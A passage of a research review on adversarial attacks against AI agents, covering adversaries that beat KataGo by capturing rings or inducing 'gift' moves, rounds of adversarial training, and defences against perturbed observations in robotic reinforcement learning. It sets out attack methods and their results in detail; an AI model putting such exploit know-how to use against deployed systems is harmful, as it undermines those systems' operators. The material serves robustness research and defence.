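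KataGo added support for transformer networks in 2026. Its developers describe them as generally much stronger than the current design for the same amount of computation, whereas Tseng and colleagues had found their own transformer networks weaker. No one appears to have published a test of whether the new networks misjudge rings. A good result would be hard to attribute to the transformer design if the networks had also trained on the ring positions added to KataGo's training data.

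### Evidence from chess

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and recommend trying the attack on strong programs in other games. Chess is an obvious candidate because Leela Chess Zero learns in much the same way as the Go programs. The evidence from chess is of inconsistent judgements, which are a different failure from losing to a weak opponent.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero on pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its left-right mirror image when neither side can castle. In some pairs, the program rated one position as good for a player and the other as bad for the same player. Such a test finds errors even when the correct value is unknown. If the program gives White a 70% expected score in one position and 30% in its equivalent,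 at least one figure must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

To exploit such an error, an opponent must steer a game into the position and then win from there. A consistency check doesn't test whether an opponent can do this, and the altered Go positions of Lan and colleagues had the same limitation. The chess results therefore show that a superhuman chess program makes mistakes a person could recognise, but not that it has a weakness as easy to exploit as KataGo's.

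Chess would also be a good game for repeating the comparison of network designs. Tseng and colleagues note that a transformer version of Leela Chess Zero won a major tournament for chess programs in 2023, so a transformer victim could be among the strongest players available. Training one adversary against that version and another against an older convolutional version would test whether either has a similar weakness, and whether an attack on one works on the other.

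## Why has training against the Go attacks not removed the weakness?

KataGo's developers and the researchers who attacked it both tried to remove the weakness through training. Each time, the program learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against but then lost to a new one. Nearly all the new adversaries still won by capturing rings of stones. KataGo seems to learn about particular kinds of ring, and there are too many kinds to cover one at a time.

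### KataGo's own remedy

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began to include self-play games that start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns from the result, including whether the ring of stones is captured. These games made up 0.08% of self-play at first, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

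Adversarial training worked against the original adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the May 2023 network beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. The undefended network, also playing without search, had lost every game.

The researchers then retrained the adversary against three successive defended networks. The training figures below are in GPU-days and exclude training carried over from earlier adversaries.

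| KataGo network | New adversary training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

(The 17.5% is only 7 wins in 40 games.)

All three adversaries capture rings. The 2023 adversary that beat the May network moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side. The adversary trained against the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left it fewer ways to attack. The last adversary built a bigger, oblong ring.

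In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the December attack to the training data, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But the new network lost to the big-ring adversary after the shortest retraining of the three, even though it had trained 4.7 times as much on attack positions as the May 2023 network.

That doesn't necessarily mean KataGo was getting easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues think the December adversary trained slowly because it had a long curriculum and had settled on a narrow kind of ring. Against the December network at 65,536 visits, the big-ring adversary also won 35% of games, while the December adversary won 27%.

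Pelrine saw something similar when he copied the attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to win once with the December attack at 512 visits, but he beat the same network with the big ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 network had another weakness, which doesn't involve rings. To encourage an adversary to find a different attack, Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that one had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary learned to get KataGo to give away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

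The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position and so stops players from capturing and recapturing forever. It goes like this:

1. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own beside a dead group of the adversary's, leaving both stones open to capture.
2. The adversary captures the two stones.
3. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but this would restore the board as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
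4. The adversary uses its next turn to secure a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if the rule didn't exist. In a game annotated on *Positional adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. Further gifts at moves 344 and 366 each revived a dead group, and the one at move 366 decided the game.

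David Wu found that the network's raw outputs didn't change when he switched the superko rule, although the network receives the rule as an input. His best guess is that similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games after a different order of moves, where the recapture is legal. The network would then have learned that the shape is safe, which is nearly always true.

Search fixes this mistake more easily than the weakness involving rings, because the damage follows within two or three moves. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine managed the attack only against KataGo at a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512. The attack is hard for a person to set up because KataGo has to search the area enough to choose a move there, but not enough to find what happens next.

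The gift adversary won no games against the original KataGo or the transformer program, even when those programs used only 4 visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the weakness was not new, and the adversary had probably just specialised in leading one particular network into those positions. After KataGo had trained on such positions, the adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

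### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted a strong Go program and spent very little of its training on attacks, while Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness. They started with the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, and trained them in turns. In each round, KataGo trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo.

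KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves in the adversary games, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data. In preliminary experiments, raising that share to 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, while lowering it to 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

| Round | Training KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits KataGo used while the adversary trained |
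|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The team then played every adversary against every version of KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each adversary usually beat the version it had trained against and all the earlier versions, though the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own targets. So whichever side had trained last usually won. Both sides could still usually beat earlier opponents, so they weren't cycling like the learner in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped it avoid cycling.

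KataGo never became completely safe even from the attacks it was trained against. In the last round, its win rate in training games against the eighth adversary levelled off at about 97%, although that adversary plays very badly apart from its one attack.

The ninth adversary, which no version of KataGo trained against, won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. In training, it had faced at most 512 visits. Its rings enclose a small diamond of four stones, whereas the second adversary built a very large group inside the ring, and the seventh and eighth used repeated captures (kos). A person can defend against all of these in the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring.

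Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final version, not those from earlier rounds. Like the gift adversary, one started from the early version that did not build rings, but it still ended up building them. It leads KataGo to hold its ring together with "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. A joint is normally safe because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut a joint, KataGo connects it, and the connecting stone leaves the whole ring open to capture.

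This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91.5% and 5% at the same visit counts, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on these games. The second adversary passes on its first few moves, which would lose some games at once if a default setting didn't stop KataGo from passing in reply.

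Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but they didn't win by searching more. The passing adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

Making KataGo more robust made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final version, which was still clearly superhuman.

### Three measures of robustness

Win rates against particular adversaries don't say how robust a program is in general, so Tseng and colleagues propose three measures.

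A program is **human-robust** if it doesn't make losing mistakes that a person would avoid. In this test, an imaginary observer who knows where the program will go wrong hands those decisions to someone of ordinary skill, without saying why. If that person would consistently and deliberately do much better, the program isn't human-robust. Because the observer picks the decisions, the person doesn't have to guess when to step in, or be better than the program at everything else. All the defended Go programs fail this test, because an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring or by not making the gift.

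**Training-compute robustness** is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games without using more compute per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less compute may exist. If the chosen share is half, the limit is never more than the compute used to train the victim, since a copy of the victim would win half the games. By that standard, the ninth adversary breaks the final KataGo at 4,096 visits but not at 65,536.

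**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly a program's results improve as its search increases. The baseline for comparison is the program's games against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. Against the strongest adversaries, every defended program needed more search to win than it needed against its own copy. The defended programs did better against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries, whose win rates fell quickly as the programs' search increased.

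The final version of KataGo therefore does quite well against the bamboo-joint adversary on the last measure and badly on the other two. Which measure matters most depends on the use, because a program with an hour to compute an answer can correct mistakes that would be fatal if it had only a second.

### What the costs say about who has the advantage

Training the successful adversaries against defended versions of KataGo took between 5% and 26% of the compute used for their victims. The figure is 5% for the bamboo-joint adversary, 6% for the gift adversary, 9% for the big-ring adversary and 26% for the ninth adversary. (For the original cyclic attack, Tseng and colleagues get 10% rather than the earlier estimate of 14%, because they put the cost of training KataGo higher.)

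These percentages show that beating a program can take much less compute than building an equally good one. They are a poor guide to how much compute the next attack will need. The big-ring adversary's total is 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of those went into the adversaries it was built from. The additional training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute behind the May 2024 network. The percentages also don't compare the compute used for attack with the compute used for defence, because nearly all of KataGo's 41,511 GPU-days went into learning to play Go.

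The 26% is even harder to interpret because the two compute totals include much of the same work. The final KataGo's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack, since KataGo needed those adversaries to train against. The ninth adversary was built on that same work, so its total of 7,337 GPU-days includes it too, with 1,005 GPU-days coming from the ninth round itself.

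In the nine rounds, which allow a direct comparison, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. This gap would favour a developer who sees each new attack early and can update the program before it does much harm, because learning to stop a known attack takes much less compute than finding it.

A defender who has to release a program and leave it alone must find the attacks before release, and so needs compute for both attack and defence. In this experiment, about 95% of the compute for the nine rounds went into finding attacks. An attacker needs only one attack that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while someone is attacking them, which would change the threat model that most of this research uses.

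The ratio of 18 also depends on when the team chose to stop. The team kept rounds 6 and 8 fairly short to save compute, and those adversaries never became very good. It also thinks it could have skipped about 420 of the GPU-days in round 4. An experiment with different stopping rules could easily get a different ratio.

### Is the pessimistic reading right?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. They also argue that Go should have been an easy case, since its rules limit what an adversary can do and the programs play far better than people. Because robustness has been hard to achieve even in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings.

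The team found a successful attack on every defended program, which strongly supports the first point. But the attacks became harder to find, as the team acknowledges in its summary, *Beyond the Board*. The table of rounds shows this fairly well. In round 1, 238 GPU-days were enough to train an adversary up to 1,024 visits. In round 5, the team used 862 GPU-days and got no further than 32 visits.

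The two adversaries trained outside the rounds also failed at 4,096 visits, a search level at which the original adversary had beaten the original KataGo 97% of the time. Only the ninth adversary did well against the final version at high search, but it had trained against every version along the way, and a real attacker might not have access to those versions.

The attacks that failed might have succeeded with more training, though. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against opponents using a lot of search. The bamboo-joint adversary had levelled off when its training stopped, and it is unknown whether it would have improved in the same way. There is also no sign that attacks needed steadily more compute over KataGo's own training run, since the attack on its latest defended network needed the least.

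Training on some attacks protects against others, up to a point. The versions of KataGo from the first four rounds got steadily better against the adversary trained on the December 2023 network, which they had not trained against. Later versions got no better. That adversary won only 5% of games against the final version. In the reverse test, the ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without any retraining. KataGo seems to have learned more about rings from the nine rounds than from a few tenths of a percent of seeded games, but it does not seem to have learned a general rule.

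Wu argues that rings vary in too many ways for training to cover. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and each nearby group has its own number of liberties. Just six such features with three possibilities each would give 729 combinations, and an adversary that finds one that works has no incentive to look for another. Self-play explores the same variety in ordinary fights but rarely produces large rings.

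In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule that breaks down. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can both be real. People find this confusing too, but they usually understand it after a few examples. Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved" because the network will still misjudge some rare combination.

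This makes the pessimistic reading convincing for the methods tried so far, but a much larger collection of attacks might still work, as Tseng and colleagues themselves suggest. Nine rounds covered only a small sample of the possible rings, and finding the attacks used up the compute. If attacks could be found with less compute, researchers could test whether the protection levels off or KataGo just needed to train on more varied attacks.

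Little direct evidence has appeared since then. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The article doesn't identify a network version or any test games, and Pelrine gave the same handicap in his much earlier win. No one appears to have published a retrained attack on a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. KataGo had already begun releasing larger and stronger networks by then, but the team didn't attack them because that would have required reworking its software.

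## Which defences against altered inputs survive stronger attackers?

Retraining KataGo protected it from attacks it had already faced, but new attacks still beat it. Similarly, many defences against altered inputs work against the attacks their designers tried, then lose most of their benefit once someone trains a stronger attacker. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defences on three simulated robots, using 2,328 attackers per agent. Their own defence did best, keeping between 47% and 86% of its normal score against the strongest attacker. On the two-legged Walker2d, three of the five older defences kept less than 7%.

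### Four kinds of defence

Simply attacking an agent while it trains often makes it perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on half of its training steps, it scored 174 on Hopper in tests without attacks, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

Their alternative penalises the policy for changing its action when its input changes slightly. They call it SA-PPO or SA-DQN, depending on the algorithm (SA stands for "state-adversarial"). It adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

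loss = ordinary loss + κ × penalty

where κ sets how much robustness counts. On these robots a PPO policy outputs an average action μ(s) and adds random noise with covariance Σ. The penalty for a state s is

½ × max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

B(s) is again the set of observations the adversary may show instead of s, so the penalty measures the largest shift in the action that any of them could cause. For DQN, the penalty is the largest amount by which a permitted change can raise another action's value above that of the action the agent originally preferred. Suppose the agent rates "up" at 5.0 and "down" at 4.5, and the worst permitted change moves these to 4.7 and 4.9, giving a penalty of 0.2. Once "up" stays ahead by a set margin under every permitted change, widening its lead no longer reduces the penalty.

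Finding the worst ŝ is the hard part. One method is convex relaxation, which computes outer bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs in B(s). The other is gradient search with added noise. The noise is needed because the penalty has its minimum of zero at ŝ = s, so the gradient there is also zero.

The SA penalty treats a harmless change of action like a disastrous one. ATLA, from Zhang and colleagues' later work, trains the agent alongside a learned attacker, aiming for

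max over policies π of min over attackers ν of J(π, ν)

where J is again the expected return. The attacker is the learned adversary described earlier, which chooses what the agent observes. Training alternates between improving the attacker against a frozen agent and improving the agent on the attacked observations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes this as a response to the failure of smoothness penalties against stronger attacks. In a variant called PA-ATLA, the attacker picks the action it wants the victim to take, and a gradient step then finds an observation that pushes the victim towards it.

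RADIAL and WocaR work with bounds on the damage instead of running a full attack. For PPO, RADIAL computes the training loss as if an adversary had made every good action as unlikely as the limits allow, and every bad one as likely. It does this one step at a time. WocaR looks further ahead by training an extra network to estimate worst-case value, using the target

reward now + γ × (lowest worst-case value among the actions an adversary could induce next)

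If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the usual next action is worth 50, the target is normally 50.5. If a permitted perturbation could make the agent choose an action worth 10 instead, the target drops to 10.9. The policy then learns to prefer actions whose worst-case values are high.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, has the same max–min form as ATLA. Its adversary disturbs the environment, for example by pushing the robot, while the agent sees the true state. RARL prepares agents for changes in mass or friction, so handling those changes well doesn't show that an agent can cope with false observations.

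### What a certificate guarantees

Convex relaxation can also prove that no attack within ε can change a trained agent's choice on the current screen. This holds if the lowest value the chosen action could have, over all inputs within ε of that screen, is above the highest value any other action could have. Zhang and colleagues certified every action their SA-DQN agent took in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner, for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

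Certifying every action in Pong also guarantees the score, because the attacked game would be identical to the normal one. In most tasks nobody can certify a score this way. A single changed action leads to states outside the recorded episode, and bounding the reward from there would require bounding the behaviour of the whole environment. But an attacker can't necessarily change an action that lacks a certificate. The Road Runner agent's score didn't fall under the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on it, a 50-step gradient attack.

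Certificates also stop at ε. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) compared three defences on Road Runner at three perturbation sizes:

| Defence | Actions certified at the smallest size | Score under attack, smallest size | Middle size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 82% | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL | 99% | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
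| WocaR | 96% | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |

The researchers could not certify any actions for any of the three at the two larger perturbation sizes. Even so, RADIAL kept most of its score at the middle size, while the others lost more than half of theirs.

Some changes don't fit the ε limit. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to guide changes to what the screen depicts. The defence in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) explicitly excludes such changes from its threat model and assumes that the agent knows ε, or an upper limit on it, while it learns.

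### How a weak attack flatters a defence

An agent with no defence can look robust if the attacks are weak. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on an ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d. The first used the value network left over from the agent's training and reduced its score by less than 1%. The second searched for the largest change in action and reduced the score by about 3%. The third, called Robust Sarsa, trained a new value estimate for the agent while its policy was held fixed, then used that estimate to choose perturbations, which reduced the score by 80%. A defence added to this agent and tested against only the first two attacks would have seemed highly effective even if it did nothing.

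Weak attacks can also spoil a defence's training. Andam and colleagues found an error in the original code for the SA penalty's noisy search. Early in training, it made the noise so small that the search hardly left its starting point, where the gradient is zero. Most later projects built on that code and inherited the error, so agents that used the noisy search were trained against weaker perturbations than their designers intended.

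Learned attackers are also trained by reinforcement learning, so their strength depends on learning rates and other settings. Poor settings produce a weak attacker, which makes the victim look strong. Andam and colleagues trained six defended agents and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD, the attacker used in PA-ATLA, that differed only in their settings. The most damaging 5% of versions, about 22 for each agent, had little in common from one agent to the next. An attacker tuned against one defence is therefore likely to underperform against another, so reusing it to compare defences favours those it wasn't tuned against.

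### Estimating the worst case from ordinary episodes

The defence that Andam and colleagues propose, adversarial importance sampling or Advis, estimates worst-case performance without running an attack. It works in five steps:

1. Let the agent act normally and record its episodes.
2. For every state visited, use convex relaxation to bound the average action the policy could output for any input within ε.
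3. For each action that turned out better than expected, calculate the lowest probability these bounds allow. For each worse one, calculate the highest.
4. Divide this worst-case probability by the action's actual probability, and multiply the ratios along the episode to get a weight.
5. Average the episodes' returns using these weights.

In a task with one decision, an agent might make the good choice, worth 10, 80% of the time and a bad choice, worth 0, the rest of the time, for a normal average of 8. If an attacker can push both probabilities to 50%, the good episodes get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the bad ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average over ten typical episodes is then (8 × 0.625 × 10 + 2 × 2.5 × 0)/10 = 5. This matches the agent's average under attack, but it is calculated from episodes without an attack.

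Long episodes make the estimate unstable. The weight of twenty choices in a row would range from 0.625²⁰, or about 0.00008, if all were good to about 90 million if all were bad. Andam and colleagues limit this by raising ε gradually during training, using short stretches of an episode, and using versions of the estimate that divide by the sum of the weights. Training then either maximises the estimate or shrinks the gap between it and the normal return. No version of the objective was best on every robot.

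The estimate isn't a guarantee, because step 3 considers each recorded action separately. The perturbation that makes one action least likely may differ from the one that makes another action least likely in the same state, so a single attack may not produce the whole set of probabilities. Whether Advis produces robust agents therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### 2,328 attackers per agent

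Andam and colleagues built their population of attackers by training three learned attacks with every combination in a grid of settings and with several random seeds. This gave 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 that output false observations directly as in ATLA (SA-RL), and 432 that use Robust Sarsa. They say earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes, and testing the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot.

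Each agent was judged mainly by its score against its worst attacker. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median scores across attackers scored almost nothing against some of them.

All six defences used PPO and the same small network. The table gives normal scores and scores against the strongest attacker:

| Defence | HalfCheetah, normal | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, normal | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, normal | Walker2d, worst |
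|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

WocaR had the best normal score on two of the three robots but the lowest worst-case score on all three. ATLA, which trains against a learned attacker, also did badly against a large population of such attackers, probably because it had trained against only one at a time, with one group of settings.

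On Walker2d, testing with SA-RL attackers alone would have made PA-ATLA the clear winner. Its score against them never fell below 4,701, more than twice Advis's 2,155. But the Robust Sarsa attack reduced PA-ATLA's score to 1,624.

Advis's lead may be smaller than it looks. Its designers ran the comparison and could choose among several objectives and estimators for each robot, which gave Advis more room for tuning. They also tested each method by itself, whereas earlier work often combined other defences with the SA penalty, so the table may understate what those combinations can do. The results on Walker2d also vary widely, with standard deviations of 1,463 for Advis and 2,097 for the SA penalty. Advis does better there when the average covers the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but the SA penalty does better when it covers more than 2%, up to 10%.

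Advis's robustness also had a price. It had the lowest normal score on Hopper, 27% below the SA penalty's.

Searching a full grid of attack settings takes a lot of compute, so Andam and colleagues tested whether a random sample would be enough. Using Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents, they tried 56 random settings and came close to the strongest attack from the grid but never beat it. A small team could probably find an attack nearly as strong with a few dozen attackers, provided it tunes them afresh for each defence.

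### Filters that do more harm than the attack

Some defences leave the agent unchanged and clean up its observations before it acts on them. Mohan and colleagues tested these in *RoAd-RL*, which combined six agents (DQN, PPO and SAC, each in LunarLander and a highway-driving task) with four attack conditions, including no attack, and eight defence conditions, including no defence. They ran each of the 192 combinations for 600 episodes.

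The next table shows selected scores, averaged over perturbation sizes. A score of 1 equals the agent's normal performance without attack or filter. Scores can fall below zero because the agent loses points for crashing the lander.

| Agent, task and attack | No filter | Averaging | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander, gradient-sign | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
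| SAC, LunarLander, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| DQN, highway, gradient-sign | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SAC, highway, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The detector compares each observation with recent ones and replaces any that look suspicious with the last one it accepted. In LunarLander this did far more damage than any attack, presumably because a falling lander's readings change quickly and the agent was steering by old ones. Rounding each input to 16 levels may be harmless for an image with thousands of pixels, but the lander agent has only eight readings and needs precise values.

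Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last three observations was the best filter for the SAC agent in the lander task. In highway driving, the attacks had no effect on the SAC agent, but averaging cut its score almost in half. The highway results don't support their conclusion that averaging "consistently achieves strong performance".

Even the gains are probably overstated, because the attacks in *RoAd-RL* use the policy's gradients without accounting for the filter applied after the attack. An adaptive attacker would know that the agent averages three observations and could push all three in the same direction.

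### Keeping the task solvable during training

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, argues against training on the strongest attack available, even if weak attacks produce weak defences, because too strong an attack can leave the agent with no reward to learn from. Its example is a narrow bridge. An agent can lose nearly all its sensor information in open country and still recover, but if the attack blinds it on the bridge, it falls every time. Attacks near the bridge usefully teach the agent to go round if there is another route, but otherwise they have to be weak enough that it can still cross.

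The proposal is to adjust the attack's strength from state to state. An attack counts as α-reward-preserving if the best policy adapted to it can still earn at least

worst-case value + α × (normal value − worst-case value)

If a state is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, an α of 0.6 means a return of 68 must remain achievable. During training, a network estimates the return for each attack size, and the method picks sizes that mostly stay within this limit.

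The experiments used a SAC agent on HalfCheetah. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust to that size but not to much larger or smaller ones. Training on random sizes protected against a wider range. The new method with α at 0.6 did better than both at every attack size and kept more of the normal score. These results are promising, but they come from only one robot and three training runs per setting. Nobody appears to have tested these agents against a large tuned population of attackers.

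Work on RARL points the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, show that an unrestricted adversary keeps knocking a simulated walker into positions from which it learns little. They define a risk R(s) that grows as the walker's torso drops or its speed falls, and give the adversary the reward

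−(agent's reward + R(s))

The adversary now loses reward when it attacks a walker that is already falling. This change raised the walker's score and made training steadier, while an adversary that attacked harder in risky states made both worse.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

All the defences so far are designed to resist small worst-case changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared how standard double DQN agents and agents trained using the SA penalty and RADIAL handle ordinary changes to the picture, such as brightness, blur, compression artefacts, a rotation of a degree or two, or a shift of one or two pixels. Making these changes requires no knowledge of the agent.

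Over a range of small increases in brightness, the defended agent failed almost completely, while the ordinarily trained agent was hardly affected. Korkmaz found similar patterns when varying contrast, rotation and compression, and concludes that training against small perturbations can leave an agent more fragile than ordinary training does.

Other results in the same study are less clear. When each change was strong enough to ruin the ordinary agents, nearly all the defended agents failed too, so these tests could hardly show them doing worse than the ordinary ones. The one large exception was in Bank Heist, where blurring the screen caused 98% of the possible loss for the ordinary agent and 99% for the RADIAL agent, but only 0.3% for the agent with the SA penalty. The evidence that defended agents are more fragile therefore comes from the tests that varied the strength of each change,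 and it does not support a general rule. The study does establish that a certificate for small pixel changes does not protect an agent against a slightly tilted screen.

Korkmaz's explanation is that gradient-based perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas brightness and geometric changes affect coarser patterns. Training an agent to ignore fine detail wouldn't be expected to make it more robust to coarser changes, and may make it rely more on coarse patterns. The frequency analysis fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* later restated the finding as a limit on how well certified agents generalise.

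No one appears to have published a direct reply. The closest is *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), in which Li, Zhang and colleagues cite Korkmaz's work and argue that robustness need not reduce normal performance. They prove that if no permitted perturbation turns a state into one with a different best action, then the best ordinary policy is also the most robust one. They attribute the vulnerability to standard training, which reduces the average error of the value estimates. An estimate that is off by 0.01 on 999 inputs and by 10 on one has an average error of only 0.02, but an attacker will look for that one input. Their method reduces the largest error instead, though *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it requires a lot of computation.

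The assumption fails in the small grid world described earlier, where neighbouring squares require different moves. Li and colleagues argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks. Even if they are right, their result covers small perturbations and performance on unaltered inputs, so it doesn't show how the same agents would perform with a brighter screen.

### Which rankings hold across algorithms and tasks?

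The oldest and best-supported ranking places the SA penalty above plain training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on attacked observations using PPO, DDPG and DQN, and the penalty scored higher in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task. Their tests predate ATLA's learned attackers, but the gaps were usually large. In Bank Heist, for instance, agents under attack scored 1,232 with the penalty and 9 without it.

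Advis has kept first place in fewer tests. Andam and colleagues repeated part of their comparison using A3C instead of PPO, with only Robust Sarsa attackers and the two defences most similar to Advis, the SA penalty and RADIAL. Advis again came first on all three robots, but on Hopper the three defences scored 996, 992 and 955, a tie given how much the results vary. With PPO on Hopper, Advis's lead over the SA penalty shrank from 640 points at the smallest attack size to 37 at the largest.

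The order below first place depends on the task. PA-ATLA came second on Walker2d and fifth on Hopper. RADIAL was clearly the best of three on Road Runner at larger perturbation sizes but fourth of six on Hopper. WocaR came last on every robot, yet it scored twice as much as SA-DQN on Road Runner at the largest perturbation size. A developer choosing between these defences can't rely on a published ranking from another task, and would need to test them on their own task with attackers tuned separately against each defence.

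## Do other training methods produce agents that are harder to exploit?

KataGo and the robots that lost to opponents lying on the ground all learned by self-play. Several other training methods provably reduce exploitability towards zero, but the proofs assume exact calculations that nobody can carry out in a game as large as Go. In the largest games where researchers have compared the methods exactly, well-tuned self-play did at least as well as the alternatives.

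### What self-play would guarantee if learning were perfect

In a two-player zero-sum game where both sides have the same options, a policy that no opponent can beat has an exploitability of zero. Self-play seems bound to find such a policy, because training should settle only when no policy beats the current one. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, cite a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the learning algorithm eventually finds a best response.

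Real algorithms often don't find one. They can get stuck where no small change helps, as the runner and blocker did. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. The agent also practises only in positions that its own games reach, so it can play badly elsewhere without losing a training game.

Training may also never settle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is especially likely in games with hidden information because good play usually requires some randomness, such as bluffing in poker. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some value-based methods can't represent a random policy. Policy-gradient methods can, but their policies tend to cycle or diverge in self-play.

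### Does cycling fade as players improve?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes that real games have the shape of a spinning top. The height of the top represents skill, and its width represents the number of playing styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play. If only weak players beat one another in cycles, this non-transitivity would pose little risk to a strong agent.

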